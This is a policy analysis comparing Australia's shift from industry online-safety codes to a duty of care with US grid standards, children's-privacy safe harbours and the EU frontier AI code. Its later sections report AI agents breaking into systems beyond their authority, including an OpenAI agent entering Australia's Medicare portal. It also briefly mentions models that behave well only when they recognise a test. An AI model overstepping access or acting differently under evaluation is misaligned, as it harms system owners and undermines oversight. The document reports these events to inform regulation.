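The case for replacing the online safety codes comes from an independent review of the Online Safety Act led by Delia Rickard, a former deputy chair of Australia's competition and consumer regulator. The government published her report in February 2025, months before eSafety registered any of the codes on AI chatbots, so she could not judge how those codes worked.

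The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) summarises the review's findings. The existing law relied on removing harmful material, enforceable codes and standards, and safety expectations that eSafety could not enforce. Rickard concluded that these measures had "delivered important protections" but could no longer cope with the scale and complexity of online harms. She recommended a duty of care that would require companies to look for and prevent foreseeable harms from their services. The UK and the European Union had already taken a similar approach.

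Two of her arguments apply particularly to AI. One is that a general duty covers new technology before anyone writes a rule about it. Under such a duty, Microsoft and Google would have had to consider the dangers of AI search in 2023 even though the industry's draft code did not mention it.

The other concerns incentives. Online services make money from keeping people's attention, sometimes through addictive design or extreme content. Rickard thought a duty of care would give companies a legal reason to put safety first where they lack a commercial one. Codes can do this too, but only for the harms they cover. The code for AI services, for example, restricts self-harm material but does not stop a companion chatbot from encouraging a child to depend on it.

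According to the Office of Impact Analysis, the review saw another benefit in its reforms: Australia would abandon a "burdensome and complicated" way of making codes without giving platforms a safe harbour. The process was indeed complicated. The associations had submitted 17 codes for eight parts of the industry, each with its own definitions and risk ratings, and a company with one chatbot might have to follow both an industry code and an eSafety standard.

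It is less clear that the new system will reduce the burden. The government estimates that the reforms will increase Australian businesses' costs by an average of A$1.4 million a year over ten years. That is a small sum for a whole country, and it includes the cost of other changes, such as new complaints procedures, but it means the reforms can't be justified as a way to save companies money. They mainly reduce the work of eSafety and the associations, which spent about a year exchanging drafts and objections on each set of codes.

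Nobody in government independently checked Rickard's reasoning before ministers relied on it. The Office of Impact Analysis accepted her review in place of the usual analysis of a proposed regulation. It checked that the options she studied were relevant to the proposal, but it does not assess the quality of such reviews.

Rickard still wanted detailed rules. Her recommendations included "code making powers to support compliance with a duty of care". Since she also wanted to move beyond co-regulation, she probably meant the regulator to write these codes, rather than industry associations. Companies would then have had both a general duty and detailed rules to follow.

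### From draft to law

According to the Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), the government responded to the review on 14 April 2026 and published a draft law on 8 September. It took comments on the draft for two weeks, which is less than the 30 days an industry association must allow for comments on a single code.

Unlike a code, the bill had to pass both houses of Parliament. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reported that the lower house approved it in October with 23 amendments. A Senate committee published the findings of its inquiry on 20 November. Because the opposition was against the bill, the government needed the votes of the Greens, a smaller party, and reached a deal with them on 24 November. The Senate passed the bill the next day by 36 votes to 23, and the lower house gave its final approval by 97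 to 43, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).

The Greens obtained two important changes, which will let individuals and groups sue companies that breach the duty and raise the maximum fine for big companies substantially. The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), set the penalty at 60,000 penalty units. At A$364 a unit, with the usual multiple of five for companies, that is A$109.2 million. The final law allows a fine of up to 5 per cent of global revenue if that is higher, which it is for companies with revenue above about A$2.2 billion. A company with revenue of A$100 billion could be fined A$5 billion, about 90 times the current maximum for disobeying a direction under a code.

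Schedule 3 of the September draft repeals Division 7 of Part 9 of the Online Safety Act, which allows eSafety to register codes and write standards. The draft brings in the duty and repeals the codes on the same day, twelve months after the bill receives royal assent and becomes law. The Express Tribune's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) also reports that the law takes effect in a year. On that timetable, the codes end in late 2027.

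The codes with duties for companion chatbots took 20 months to make and would be in force for about 21 months before being replaced. AI companies' first reports aren't due until March 2027, so there might be only one round of reports before then, and Australia will have little chance to learn whether the codes worked.

Removing the old system also carries a political risk. Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, promised to repeal the new law if his party wins the 2028 election. If a future Parliament repealed the law without restoring the power to make codes and standards, Australia would have weaker online safety rules than it had in 2025.

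### Who will write the details?

Under the September draft, a company must "ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, a safe online environment". To decide what is reasonably practicable, a court would consider:

- how likely the harm is and how serious it could be;
- what the company knew, or should have known, about the risk and about ways to reduce it;
- whether suitable ways to reduce it were available;
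- what they would cost and how much they would intrude on people's privacy, including whether either is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk.

Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives teenagers instructions for self-harm, and a better filter would cost A$1 million a year. If the company valued the harm the filter would prevent at A$900,000, the filter would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the draft, the company would still struggle to defend not buying it, because the harm is severe and the cost is only slightly higher than the benefit. The draft's definition is very similar to one in Australian workplace safety law, so judges would already have some experience applying it.

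The wording seems to have changed before the bill passed. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) quotes the law as requiring services to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment". eSafety had objected to the word "appropriate" in the industry's first social media draft because it could excuse ineffective measures. The new wording could have the same weakness, depending on how courts weigh factors such as cost and privacy.

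The draft is more specific about risk assessments. Every year, and before any change that could create new risks, a company would have to write down the foreseeable harms from its service, who might suffer them, and how likely and severe they are. It would also have to record what it is doing about them, how well it expects those measures to work, and why. This would close a gap in the code for AI services, under which a company that rated itself low risk did not have to test its models.

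eSafety can ask to see an assessment and can require companies to use particular benchmarks or measurements in preparing it. For an AI company, that could mean a standard test of how often a model produces dangerous answers. These requirements would be legislative instruments, which Parliament can normally strike down, so they would receive democratic scrutiny that the industry codes did not.

The draft gives eSafety less power over what companies do after the assessment. eSafety may publish guidelines "to assist" companies and may direct a particular company to take a specified action, but the sections that set out the duty do not include the power Rickard proposed to write binding codes. The repeal also ends eSafety's own standards, which are stricter than the industry's codes in several ways. For example, an AI company must currently check its training data for child sexual abuse material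 and tell eSafety when it decides to add a risky new feature. Under the draft, eSafety might have to persuade a court that the general duty requires checks on training data. A company would have to assess a new feature in advance, but section 26A would require it to send the assessment to eSafety only if eSafety asked.

The draft bill would let the communications minister add to the lists of harmful material and harmful design features, exempt services from the duty, and require services to offer users specified controls. The minister would have to seek eSafety's advice and take it into account for most of these decisions, but the draft does not list the decision on user controls among them. The minister had no similar role in registering industry codes, so the reform shifts influence over the rules from the industry to the government. According to The Express Tribune, most technology companies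 opposed the bill because it would give officials some discretion over what counts as harmful.

The main differences between the two systems are:

| | Industry codes | New duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detail | Industry associations, subject to eSafety's approval | The minister and eSafety, under the September draft |
| When a company first risks a penalty | When it disobeys a direction to comply | When it breaches the duty |
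| Maximum penalty for a company | A$54.6 million | A$109 million or 5 per cent of global revenue |
| Who can take a company to court | eSafety | eSafety and users |

### What the law means for AI chatbots

The Act covers AI chatbots, games, apps and other online services. Stan reports that the Act will bar chatbots from building emotional intimacy with children, a danger that neither the industry's codes nor eSafety's standard covered.

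The government did not plan this rule carefully either. The September draft named five design features that could harm people's behaviour, such as endless feeds and view counts, all of them typical of social media. The draft's general language on serious harm to children might have covered emotional dependence on a chatbot, but the specific rule was added only when the lower house amended the bill. Industry, eSafety and the government all overlooked dangers from AI in their early drafts, so having officials write the rules instead of companies does not solve that problem. An open legislative process at least gave other people a chance to fill the gap.

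Somebody will also have to write more detailed guidance on the new rule. For example, a chatbot might remember that a 12-year-old had a bad day at school and ask about it the next morning, which could be harmless politeness or the start of an unhealthy attachment. Developers can see how children respond to features such as memory, affectionate language and messages asking them to come back. A regulator without that information might ban useful features or miss harmful ones. But it could require companies to hand over the information without letting them write the rule.

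The September draft would make it easier for eSafety to gather its own evidence. Its staff and approved researchers could test a service using fake accounts, called "sock puppets". An official could pose as a child to see how a companion chatbot behaves, instead of relying on the company's description. eSafety could also use a service to generate AI material, but only where doing so is not a crime, which may prevent it from testing for the worst material. DIGI, the association that led work on the industry's search code, says the powers to use fake accounts and obtain information about people's use of online services raise serious privacy issues.

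### Is the duty too vague?

After the bill passed, Jenny Duxbury, DIGI's interim managing director, said it "remains too vague" and left businesses unsure how to comply. Johnson and Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued in *Comments to Australia’s Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications* that the bill's definitions were too broad and that letting users sue would lead to frivolous lawsuits.

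The codes DIGI helped to write were often vague too, but vagueness is much riskier for companies under the new law. Under the codes, a company could wait for eSafety's direction and avoid a penalty by obeying it, whereas now it can be fined or sued for getting it wrong the first time.

Some of the definitions are hard to apply. The law covers material that "encourages or promotes hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality" and material that "glorifies crime". A chatbot could produce either while helping a student write a novel or summarise a historical speech. Anika Wells, the communications minister, said the rule on women was aimed at content that promotes violence and harassment to children, not at opinions about feminism, but a court would start with the words of the law. Parliament narrowed at least one definition, changing encouragement of "harmful practices" in the September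 draft to "seriously harmful practices" in the final law.

Before the government published the draft, the department responsible for the reforms had already accepted that services might moderate content more strictly than intended, according to the Office of Impact Analysis. The department said that guidance would help companies judge the risks. It thereby conceded part of DIGI's argument, since companies would need less guidance if the law were clear.

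The department also worried that small, low-risk services would think they had to comply. The final law excludes low-risk services, and Wells gave a café's or a bookkeeper's website as examples. That is better than the industry's first draft for websites, which did not clearly exempt a personal website. But a small community forum where strangers talk to each other is riskier than a café's website, and the volunteers who run it may have more trouble working out whether the law applies to them.

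A safe harbour would remove much of the uncertainty for companies, but it would also leave them little reason to deal with dangers that a code had missed. The government's rationale refers to this problem. The Online Safety Act did not give codes an explicit safe harbour, but in practice they could limit what eSafety demanded, because the wider safety expectations were unenforceable. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), a law firm's account of the September draft, says the new system replaces those expectations as well as the codes and standards.

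So DIGI is right that the duty leaves companies uncertain, but some of that uncertainty is deliberate. If a company does not know exactly where the limit is, it has to think about the harm itself. This works best when the company knows more about the danger than the regulator does, as AI developers often do. It works badly when a company can protect itself by removing lawful material, because users then lose access to that material.

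The code-making powers Rickard recommended could have reduced the uncertainty without a safe harbour. eSafety could have written binding minimum rules on matters it understood well, such as detecting known abuse images, while the general duty covered everything else. A company that followed those rules could still have been liable if it ignored another obvious danger. The September draft provides for binding minimum rules on risk assessments and user controls but leaves most safeguards to guidelines, directions to individual companies and the courts.

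The right to sue will help to settle what the duty means, though slowly. Companies will learn a little more from each judgment about which precautions the law requires, but only after someone has suffered harm and brought a case. Lawsuits also give the public some of the role that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for public interest groups, but no say when the minister and eSafety write the rules.

### A separate regulator for AI

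On 18 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was using for research entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency affected, 84 days later, on 10 September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives these dates and reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. The agent did access "public and non-public files", according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*.

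In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal measures for controlling such agents (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). OpenAI chose these measures itself, though they may still be sensible.

In September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that new AI laws, starting in 2027, might require companies to report security breaches. On 10 November, the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator in response to the breach, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the plans include "significant penalties".

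A developer could follow every online safety rule and still let an incident like this happen. The codes deal with harmful material that people see or generate, and the new duty mainly covers the safety of people using online services. The Medicare agent was a research model that broke into somebody else's computer system.

If the government asks developers to draft any of the new rules, experience in telecommunications and online safety suggests that the regulator should be able to write a rule at any time, without first waiting for an industry draft to fail. The regulator should itself write the rules that companies have the most reason to weaken, such as a deadline for reporting breaches. A company may want time to investigate and limit the damage to its reputation, while the victim needs to know at once. The regulator needs no special knowledge of AI to set a deadline of, say, three days.

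Rules for containing an agent during research are much harder to write. The developer knows what tools the agent can use, how it might reach the internet and which safeguards have already failed. Officials will need that information, and the developer's engineers may be the best people to propose technical measures. But the regulator would need its own experts to judge the proposals, and access to the developer's systems to check whether the measures work.

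## What have electricity and children's privacy shown?

Two American schemes have relied on privately written rules for much longer than Australia's online safety scheme has. The electricity industry writes reliability standards that bind every company on the grid. In children's privacy, private organisations run voluntary programmes, and a company that follows its programme's rules is treated as complying with the law. Both schemes have run long enough to show what happens to industry rules in the years after a regulator approves them.

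### Who writes the rules for the grid

American utilities followed voluntary reliability rules from 1968, when they formed the council that became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which relied on peer pressure. In August 2003 a blackout cut off more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that companies had contributed directly to the blackout by breaking NERC's standards. Two years later, Congress made the standards mandatory by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) reports that lawmakers used NERC's proposed wording almost verbatim, so the industry helped to design the procedure as well as the rules.

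Congress put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), where First and Faugust are lawyers, in charge of oversight. Section 215, which is in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, divides the work as follows:

- NERC writes each standard and files it with FERC. NERC has to be independent of the companies that own, run and use the grid, but must give them and others a fair say.
- FERC may approve a standard if it is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest".
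- If FERC disapproves of any part, it must send the standard back. It cannot rewrite the text.
- FERC may order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter.
- FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but must not defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition.

The exception for competition is sensible. Industry engineers probably know more than FERC about how a transformer fails, but their employers may benefit from a rule that rivals can't afford to follow. FERC has also decided that "due weight" means NERC has to explain its technical reasons and FERC gives weight to the explanation, without presuming that NERC is right.

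Before NERC files a standard, the industry normally votes on it. Under NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023), at least 75 per cent of registered voters must respond, and at least two-thirds of the weighted vote must be in favour. The voters belong to ten segments, including generators, electricity users and government bodies, and each segment has equal weight regardless of size.

One of the ballots in NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) has 346 votes in favour and 116 against, or 75 per cent support. Weighting lowers support to about 69 per cent, which is only just enough to pass. The weighting prevents a large group of utilities from outvoting everyone else, but it also makes a standard easier to block. If all ten segments vote, four segments united against a standard can defeat it even if the other six support it unanimously.

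### How FERC gets stronger rules without writing them

In the bargaining model described earlier, a regulator that can't write its own rule has to accept weak drafts. FERC has partly avoided this problem. In 2007 it considered NERC's first 107 mandatory standards and approved 83 of them, but ordered NERC to improve 56 of those. The weak rules took effect while NERC worked on better ones. FERC postponed its decision on the other 24 until NERC supplied more information.

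First and Faugust count only three standards that FERC has ever sent back. But FERC issued 819 directives to write or change standards over the nine years to March 2016, so the small number of refusals doesn't mean it was satisfied with the industry's drafts. It had warned NERC early on that a standard need not require the best practice, but must not be a "lowest common denominator" compromise that left the grid poorly protected.

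By 2010 both sides were unhappy. Industry groups said that FERC's detailed directives ignored NERC's expertise and took engineers away from their jobs. FERC complained that NERC had promised to write most standards within 12 months and complicated ones within 15, but was taking almost 22 on average. After three years, NERC had dealt with only about 15 per cent of the directives in FERC's first big order. In at least one case, voters had delayed a required change indefinitely by rejecting it.

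FERC responded by making NERC change its procedures. If the industry's vote does not produce a standard that satisfies a FERC directive, NERC's board can now send the draft back with instructions, hold a technical conference and then a vote with a 60 per cent threshold, or have a new draft prepared. FERC explained that NERC had to respond to a directive but could choose how. Since 2023 the board has also been able to step in under "extraordinary circumstances" when the industry fails to produce a standard.

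The standards may well have prevented some blackouts. Trees touching power lines were one of the causes of the 2003 blackout, and a mandatory standard now requires companies to control vegetation near their lines. Trees have still caused outages since then, but none has spread across the grid as the 2003 blackout did. The worst, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers. First and Faugust acknowledge that this may be luck. Big blackouts were rare before the standards too, so twenty years without one caused by trees is encouraging but not conclusive.

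### Ninety days for physical security

On 16 April 2013, attackers with guns destroyed the Metcalf electricity substation in San Jose, California, according to Energy Policy Update (2014). Press coverage and concern in Congress followed, and on 7 March 2014 FERC ordered NERC to write a standard on physical security. NERC had 90 days, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Develop Reliability Standards to Address Physical Security* (2014). The standard would require companies to identify their critical sites, then make and carry out plans to protect them.

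NERC supported the order and, as Van Ness Feldman reported, planned to shorten its usual periods for drafting and voting. It submitted the standard in May, ahead of the deadline. FERC approved it in November, 19 months after the attack, and required one change. Almost 11 of those months passed before FERC issued its original order.

In December 2022, after more attacks on substations, FERC told NERC to examine whether the standard was adequate. NERC's staff found that companies were inconsistent in how they assessed which sites were critical. This may be partly because the rule was written in 90 days, and it is quicker to agree on a general requirement to assess risk than on a method for doing it.

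FERC did not order NERC to revise the standard this time, and the revision took far longer than the original. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) records four ballots, in which support rose from 12 per cent in July 2024 to 47 per cent that November, 57 per cent in July 2025 and 79 per cent in May 2026. Some companies objected to the cost of assessing their sites every three years instead of every five, and of having outsiders verify the results more often.

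### Fourteen years for cold weather

In February 2011 freezing weather caused power cuts in the south-western United States, and NERC began work on a standard to prepare the grid for cold. But in 2013 its Reliability Issues Steering Committee ranked extreme weather as a "low priority". It concluded that the 2011 outages had only isolated effects and that voluntary guidelines were enough, so NERC dropped the project. First and Faugust call the decision perhaps one of NERC's most regrettable missteps.

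Cold weather disrupted the grid again in 2014, and NERC relied on guidelines and training. It started a new project only after a third event in 2018. A 2019 survey found that a third of power plant owners and operators still had no provisions for winter.

NERC had not finished the standards when a storm hit Texas and nearby states in February 2021. Over 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025). Grid operators had to impose the largest controlled power cuts in American history.

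NERC submitted its first cold-weather standards four months later. They required owners to have plans for protecting their plants from freezing, inspect the protections every year and train staff. Later versions required owners to fix the problems they found, but FERC twice approved a version and ordered NERC to improve it:

- In February 2023 it objected that owners could exempt themselves for vague technical or commercial reasons. They also had five years to protect existing plants, and some repairs had no deadline at all.
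- In June 2024 it said the exemptions were still ambiguous. It gave NERC nine months to clarify them, arrange for someone to check each one, and shorten the deadlines for repairs.

The industry voted against the changes. Support in the last ballot was only 44.54 per cent, about two percentage points higher than in the one before, so in January 2025 NERC's board used its power to bypass the vote (NERC, 2025). NERC submitted the new standard in April, FERC approved it in September, and it took effect on 1 October 2025, more than fourteen years after the outages that first prompted the work.

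Under this version, an owner generally has 24 months to repair existing freeze protection and 48 months to add new protection. Some plants may therefore remain poorly protected until 2029. Plants that start operating in or after October 2027 must be ready for the cold when they open, unless they qualify for an exemption. An enforcement body must confirm each exemption, and the owner must review it at least every three years.

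An owner can still claim an exemption if the work would make it close a plant early or cancel a new one. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, told FERC that nobody could judge such claims objectively. A council of grid operators also called these grounds subjective. FERC approved the standard anyway. It will receive reports every two years on whether the rules work and whether enforcement bodies apply them consistently, according to its *Reliability Standard Updates* (2025). Those reports should show whether owners are using the exemptions to avoid expensive work.

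In early 2026 severe cold and ice affected two-thirds of North America. NERC's president, Jim Robb, congratulated the industry on performing better than in earlier storms. This is a good sign, but Robb runs the organisation that wrote the standards. The newest standard had been in force for only about four months, so the improvement could also reflect older versions, or what owners had learned from the Texas disaster.

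### Why was physical security so much faster?

The most obvious reason is FERC's order. Three recent projects, all described by NERC, suggest that an order with a deadline makes a difference:

| Standard | What prompted the work | FERC deadline? | Support in first ballot | Time until a ballot passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring more equipment for cyberattacks | FERC order, June 2025 | Yes | 84% | 7 months |
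| Revising physical security | FERC review, December 2022 | No | 12% | 3 years 5 months |
| Reporting sudden losses of solar and similar power | NERC report, November 2020 | No | 32% | 5 years 2 months |

Three projects are too few to prove much, and the cybersecurity change was fairly simple because it extended an existing rule to more equipment. But the physical security standard is a closer comparison because the same organisation worked on the same subject in 2014 and in 2022. The work took less than three months with a deadline and more than three years without one.

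FERC could have ordered a cold-weather standard too. Between 2013 and 2016 it ordered standards on solar storms, physical attacks and the security of suppliers. First and Faugust infer that FERC orders a standard when a threat is serious and NERC seems unlikely to deal with it in time. Cold weather arguably met both conditions by 2013, when NERC dropped its project. The two lawyers blame NERC for that decision, but for years FERC did not use its power to reverse it.

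Publicity may explain the difference better than the amount of harm does. The gunmen who shot at the Metcalf substation caused no major blackout, but they alarmed Congress more than frozen power plants did. An industry committee could call the 2011 cold an isolated event, and the rest of the country had little reason to object.

Cost became more important once FERC did set deadlines for cold-weather rules. The physical security standard applied only to the most critical sites, while the cold-weather rules could require work at power plants across the country. Many owners worried about how they would recover the money, and FERC refused to delay the standard until that was settled. The deadline forced NERC to produce a draft, but the owners could still vote against a rule they didn't want to pay for, and NERC's board had to overrule them.

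NERC has since decided that its process is too slow. In February 2026 its board accepted proposals to collect comments early and hold a formal vote only at the end, to confirm that the industry agrees. The proposals would also merge some voting segments and create a broader one for the public interest. NERC hopes to have new rules ready for its board in spring 2027. The changes should save time on drafts that most companies can accept, but may save less on expensive rules, such as those on cold weather, where companies disagree about who should pay.

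### Children's privacy: companies choose their inspector

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites and apps aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writes the detailed rule and enforces it. The Act also allows industry groups and others to write guidelines and submit them to the FTC, which must approve or reject them within 180 days. Companies that follow approved guidelines get a safe harbour.

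The guidelines must give children at least substantially the same protection as the FTC's rule. This test is much firmer than Australia's "appropriate community safeguards", because the FTC can compare a draft with its own text. Companies that don't join a programme still have to obey the rule. This approach avoids two common problems with industry codes, vague approval tests and companies escaping regulation by staying out, but it gives the industry less opportunity to contribute expertise because most of the requirements already exist.

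The programmes' more important job is inspection. They must review each member at least once a year and discipline those that break the guidelines. The FTC approved the first programme in 2001, and by 2025 six organisations were running programmes. They compete for members, who pay them fees. Because membership is voluntary, a programme that is too strict may lose members, whether or not they join a more relaxed one.

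TRUSTe, which ran one of the programmes, also sold privacy seals for other kinds of website. In 2014 the FTC accused it of failing to carry out more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. The reviews covered several of its seals, so the total does not show how many children's sites went unchecked. The settlement also required TRUSTe to keep better records and give the FTC more information about its children's programme.

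Three years later TRUSTe paid another $100,000 to settle a case brought by New York's attorney general, this time about children's privacy. TRUSTe automatically scanned its clients' websites for tracking technology, but for some clients the scans had left out most or all of the pages meant for children. Those websites could therefore display a seal even though nobody had properly checked their children's pages.

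The FTC has removed only one organisation from its list, Aristotle International, whose programme it approved in 2012. In 2021 FTC staff warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members sufficiently, and said they would recommend withdrawing its approval. Aristotle left the scheme, and the FTC announced its removal that August, twenty years after approving the first programme. Companies that had relied on Aristotle lost their legal protection from then on, but Aristotle did not pay a fine.

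Two cases do not show how well the typical programme works. For *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"*, Reyes and colleagues (2018) ran automated tests on 5,855 popular free children's Android apps and found that most were potentially breaking the Act, often because of other companies' software built into them. Few of the apps belonged to a safe harbour programme, but potential violations were common among those that did. The tests recorded what data the apps sent and did not establish in each case that a company had broken the law.

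The FTC changed its rule in 2025. Programmes must now publish lists of their members and the products they have certified, so parents and competitors can check a company's claim to be a member. They must tell the FTC more about complaints, punishments and their own business models, and review how well members secure children's data. Every three years, they must describe the technology they use to check members. These changes would have made TRUSTe's and Aristotle's failures easier to notice. But companies still choose and pay the programmes that inspect them, so the underlying incentive has not changed.

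### How much of this applies to AI?

When a city loses power, everyone knows at once, and engineers can usually work out what happened from the records. They also know how to take preventive measures such as insulating pipes and trimming trees. Even so, cold-weather rules took more than fourteen years, because the industry influenced which dangers took priority and how much it would have to pay to prevent them.

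Some AI hazards resemble grid failures in that investigators can often trace what happened and companies can fix the weakness. Examples are the theft of a model or an AI agent breaking into a computer system. A regulator could order developers to write a security standard within a few months, much as FERC did after Metcalf, and expect something useful.

Other AI hazards are harder to see, and nobody fully understands how to prevent them. A model might behave well in tests because it recognises them as tests. Researchers can look for this, but they can't measure it as reliably as the voltage on a power line. If a regulator demanded a standard in 90 days, developers would probably produce a list of procedures, and neither side would know how much those procedures improved safety. It would make more sense to require a first version quickly and set dates for reviewing it against new evidence.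 FERC's practice of approving a standard and ordering improvements at the same time would suit this approach.

The regulator should also decide which hazards need a rule. An industry committee ranked cold weather as a low priority even though it had already caused outages. AI developers could more easily dismiss a danger that has not yet caused visible harm, especially if preventing it would delay a profitable product. But this power is not enough on its own, since FERC had it and still failed to act on cold weather. One remedy would be to require the regulator to respond publicly, by a deadline, whenever an official investigation recommends a new rule.

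Utilities have a reason to care about each other's safety that AI companies may lack. They share one grid, so a mistake by one company can black out its neighbours. A former president of NERC said that every owner therefore had an interest in its neighbours prioritising reliability. AI developers share the damage to public trust when one of them causes a disaster, but they also compete for customers, and a careful company may lose business to a careless one. They would probably be less willing than utilities to vote for strict rules, so a two-thirds vote could be an even bigger obstacle.

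The grid scheme is already starting to deal with dangers from AI. Large data centres can suddenly disconnect from the grid, and losing so much demand within seconds can destabilise it. NERC has recorded many such disconnections since 2022. It plans to submit its first standards on the problem by the end of 2026, and its draft criteria would extend the scheme to data centres and similar sites that use at least 20 megawatts and connect at a high enough voltage. In the meantime, it issued an alert in May that urged grid companies to take seven precautions and required them to report back by August. An AI regulator could use alerts in the same way when it learns of a new danger, so that companies can start to act before a binding rule is ready.

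Children's privacy is the better comparison for hidden hazards. Parents can't see an app sending a child's data to an advertiser, just as users can't see whether a developer has tested a model properly, so both depend on whoever does the checking. The outside auditors that six AI companies have agreed to hire will face the same conflict of interest as TRUSTe if the companies choose them, pay them and can replace them. A regulator could assign the auditors, or pay them from a levy on developers, so that a strict auditor would not lose work. It should also repeat some of the tests, because the gaps in TRUSTe's scans became clear only when someone checked which pages they covered.

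## How do frontier AI rules divide drafting from approval?

The European Union had independent experts, rather than developers, draft its detailed code for developers of frontier AI, and officials then judged the result. American proposals would have the government license private bodies to write or apply the standards. Under the White House accord of September 2026, companies set their own standards, and no official has to approve them.

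### The European code: experts draft and companies comment

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test and secure them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Article 56 leaves most of the detail on how to do this to codes of practice.

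Article 56 lets the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, invite developers to help draw up a code, which would have allowed something close to Australian industry drafting. The AI Office instead appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to draft the code. Most were researchers at universities and non-profit institutes, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI. Nearly a thousand participants, including developers, campaign groups and academics, commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The chairs published the final *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 10 July 2025. On 1 August, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate.

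In Australia, the associations based their first drafts on what their members were willing to accept, and eSafety had to argue for stronger ones. The European chairs had no product to protect, so they could start from what they thought would make models safer. Their code covers risks that the Australian rules for AI services do not, such as loss of human control and help with cyberattacks.

But no company has to sign the code. The chairs knew while writing it that it would be of little use if every major developer refused to sign, so developers had some bargaining power even though they did not draft it. They had less than an Australian association has, because a company that refuses to sign still has to obey the Act.

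The chairs finished the code about nine months after the first meeting in September 2024, ten weeks past the Act's deadline. The Australian codes took about a year or longer from request to registration. But the Commission could not fine developers until 2 August 2026, about 22 months after the first meeting, which is no faster than most of the Australian codes.

### How two safety provisions changed

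The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models would have to assess. The draft of March 2025 moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider. The final code names four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
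- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so they cannot ignore discrimination. But they can more easily conclude that discrimination needs no full assessment. There is a reasonable case for the change, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too.

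The rule on outside testing became firmer and then narrower. The first draft referred in general terms to involving independent experts. By March 2025, the draft required an independent assessment of systemic risk before release, with some exceptions. The final code requires outside evaluators to test the model, a smaller task than judging the developer's whole case that the model is safe. A developer can skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exemption is practical while few evaluators exist, but it gives developers less reason to help new ones get started.

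Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, argued in *Coded for privileged access* (2025) that developers had better access to the drafters than anyone else. Developers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most other participants relied mainly on written comments and large online meetings.

The Commission had announced the workshops in advance. It explained that developers were the code's main addressees, and it promised to share minutes with the other participants. That explanation is a fair reason to ask developers what is technically possible, but a weaker reason to hear them separately on which risks belong in the code, since a civil rights group may know more about those risks.

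The evidence does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Unequal access makes it more likely that companies caused the changes, but the chairs received comments from hundreds of other people and may have changed their minds for other reasons. Published drafts at least let outsiders see what changed and when. Australians had to reconstruct much of this history for their own codes from eSafety's letters.

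### What signing changes

The companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and said the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

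A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code. A company that does not sign has to show compliance another way and can expect more requests for information. The Act reserves a legal presumption of compliance for companies that follow formal European technical standards, so signing the code does not provide a full safe harbour.

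Companies can be fined for breaching the Act, not the code. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents, test models itself and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. The AI Office had promised to treat signatories still implementing the code during the first year as acting in good faith. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

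Signing did not prevent serious failures. Both OpenAI and Anthropic later reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The code gives signatories five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving a covered model. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare incident.

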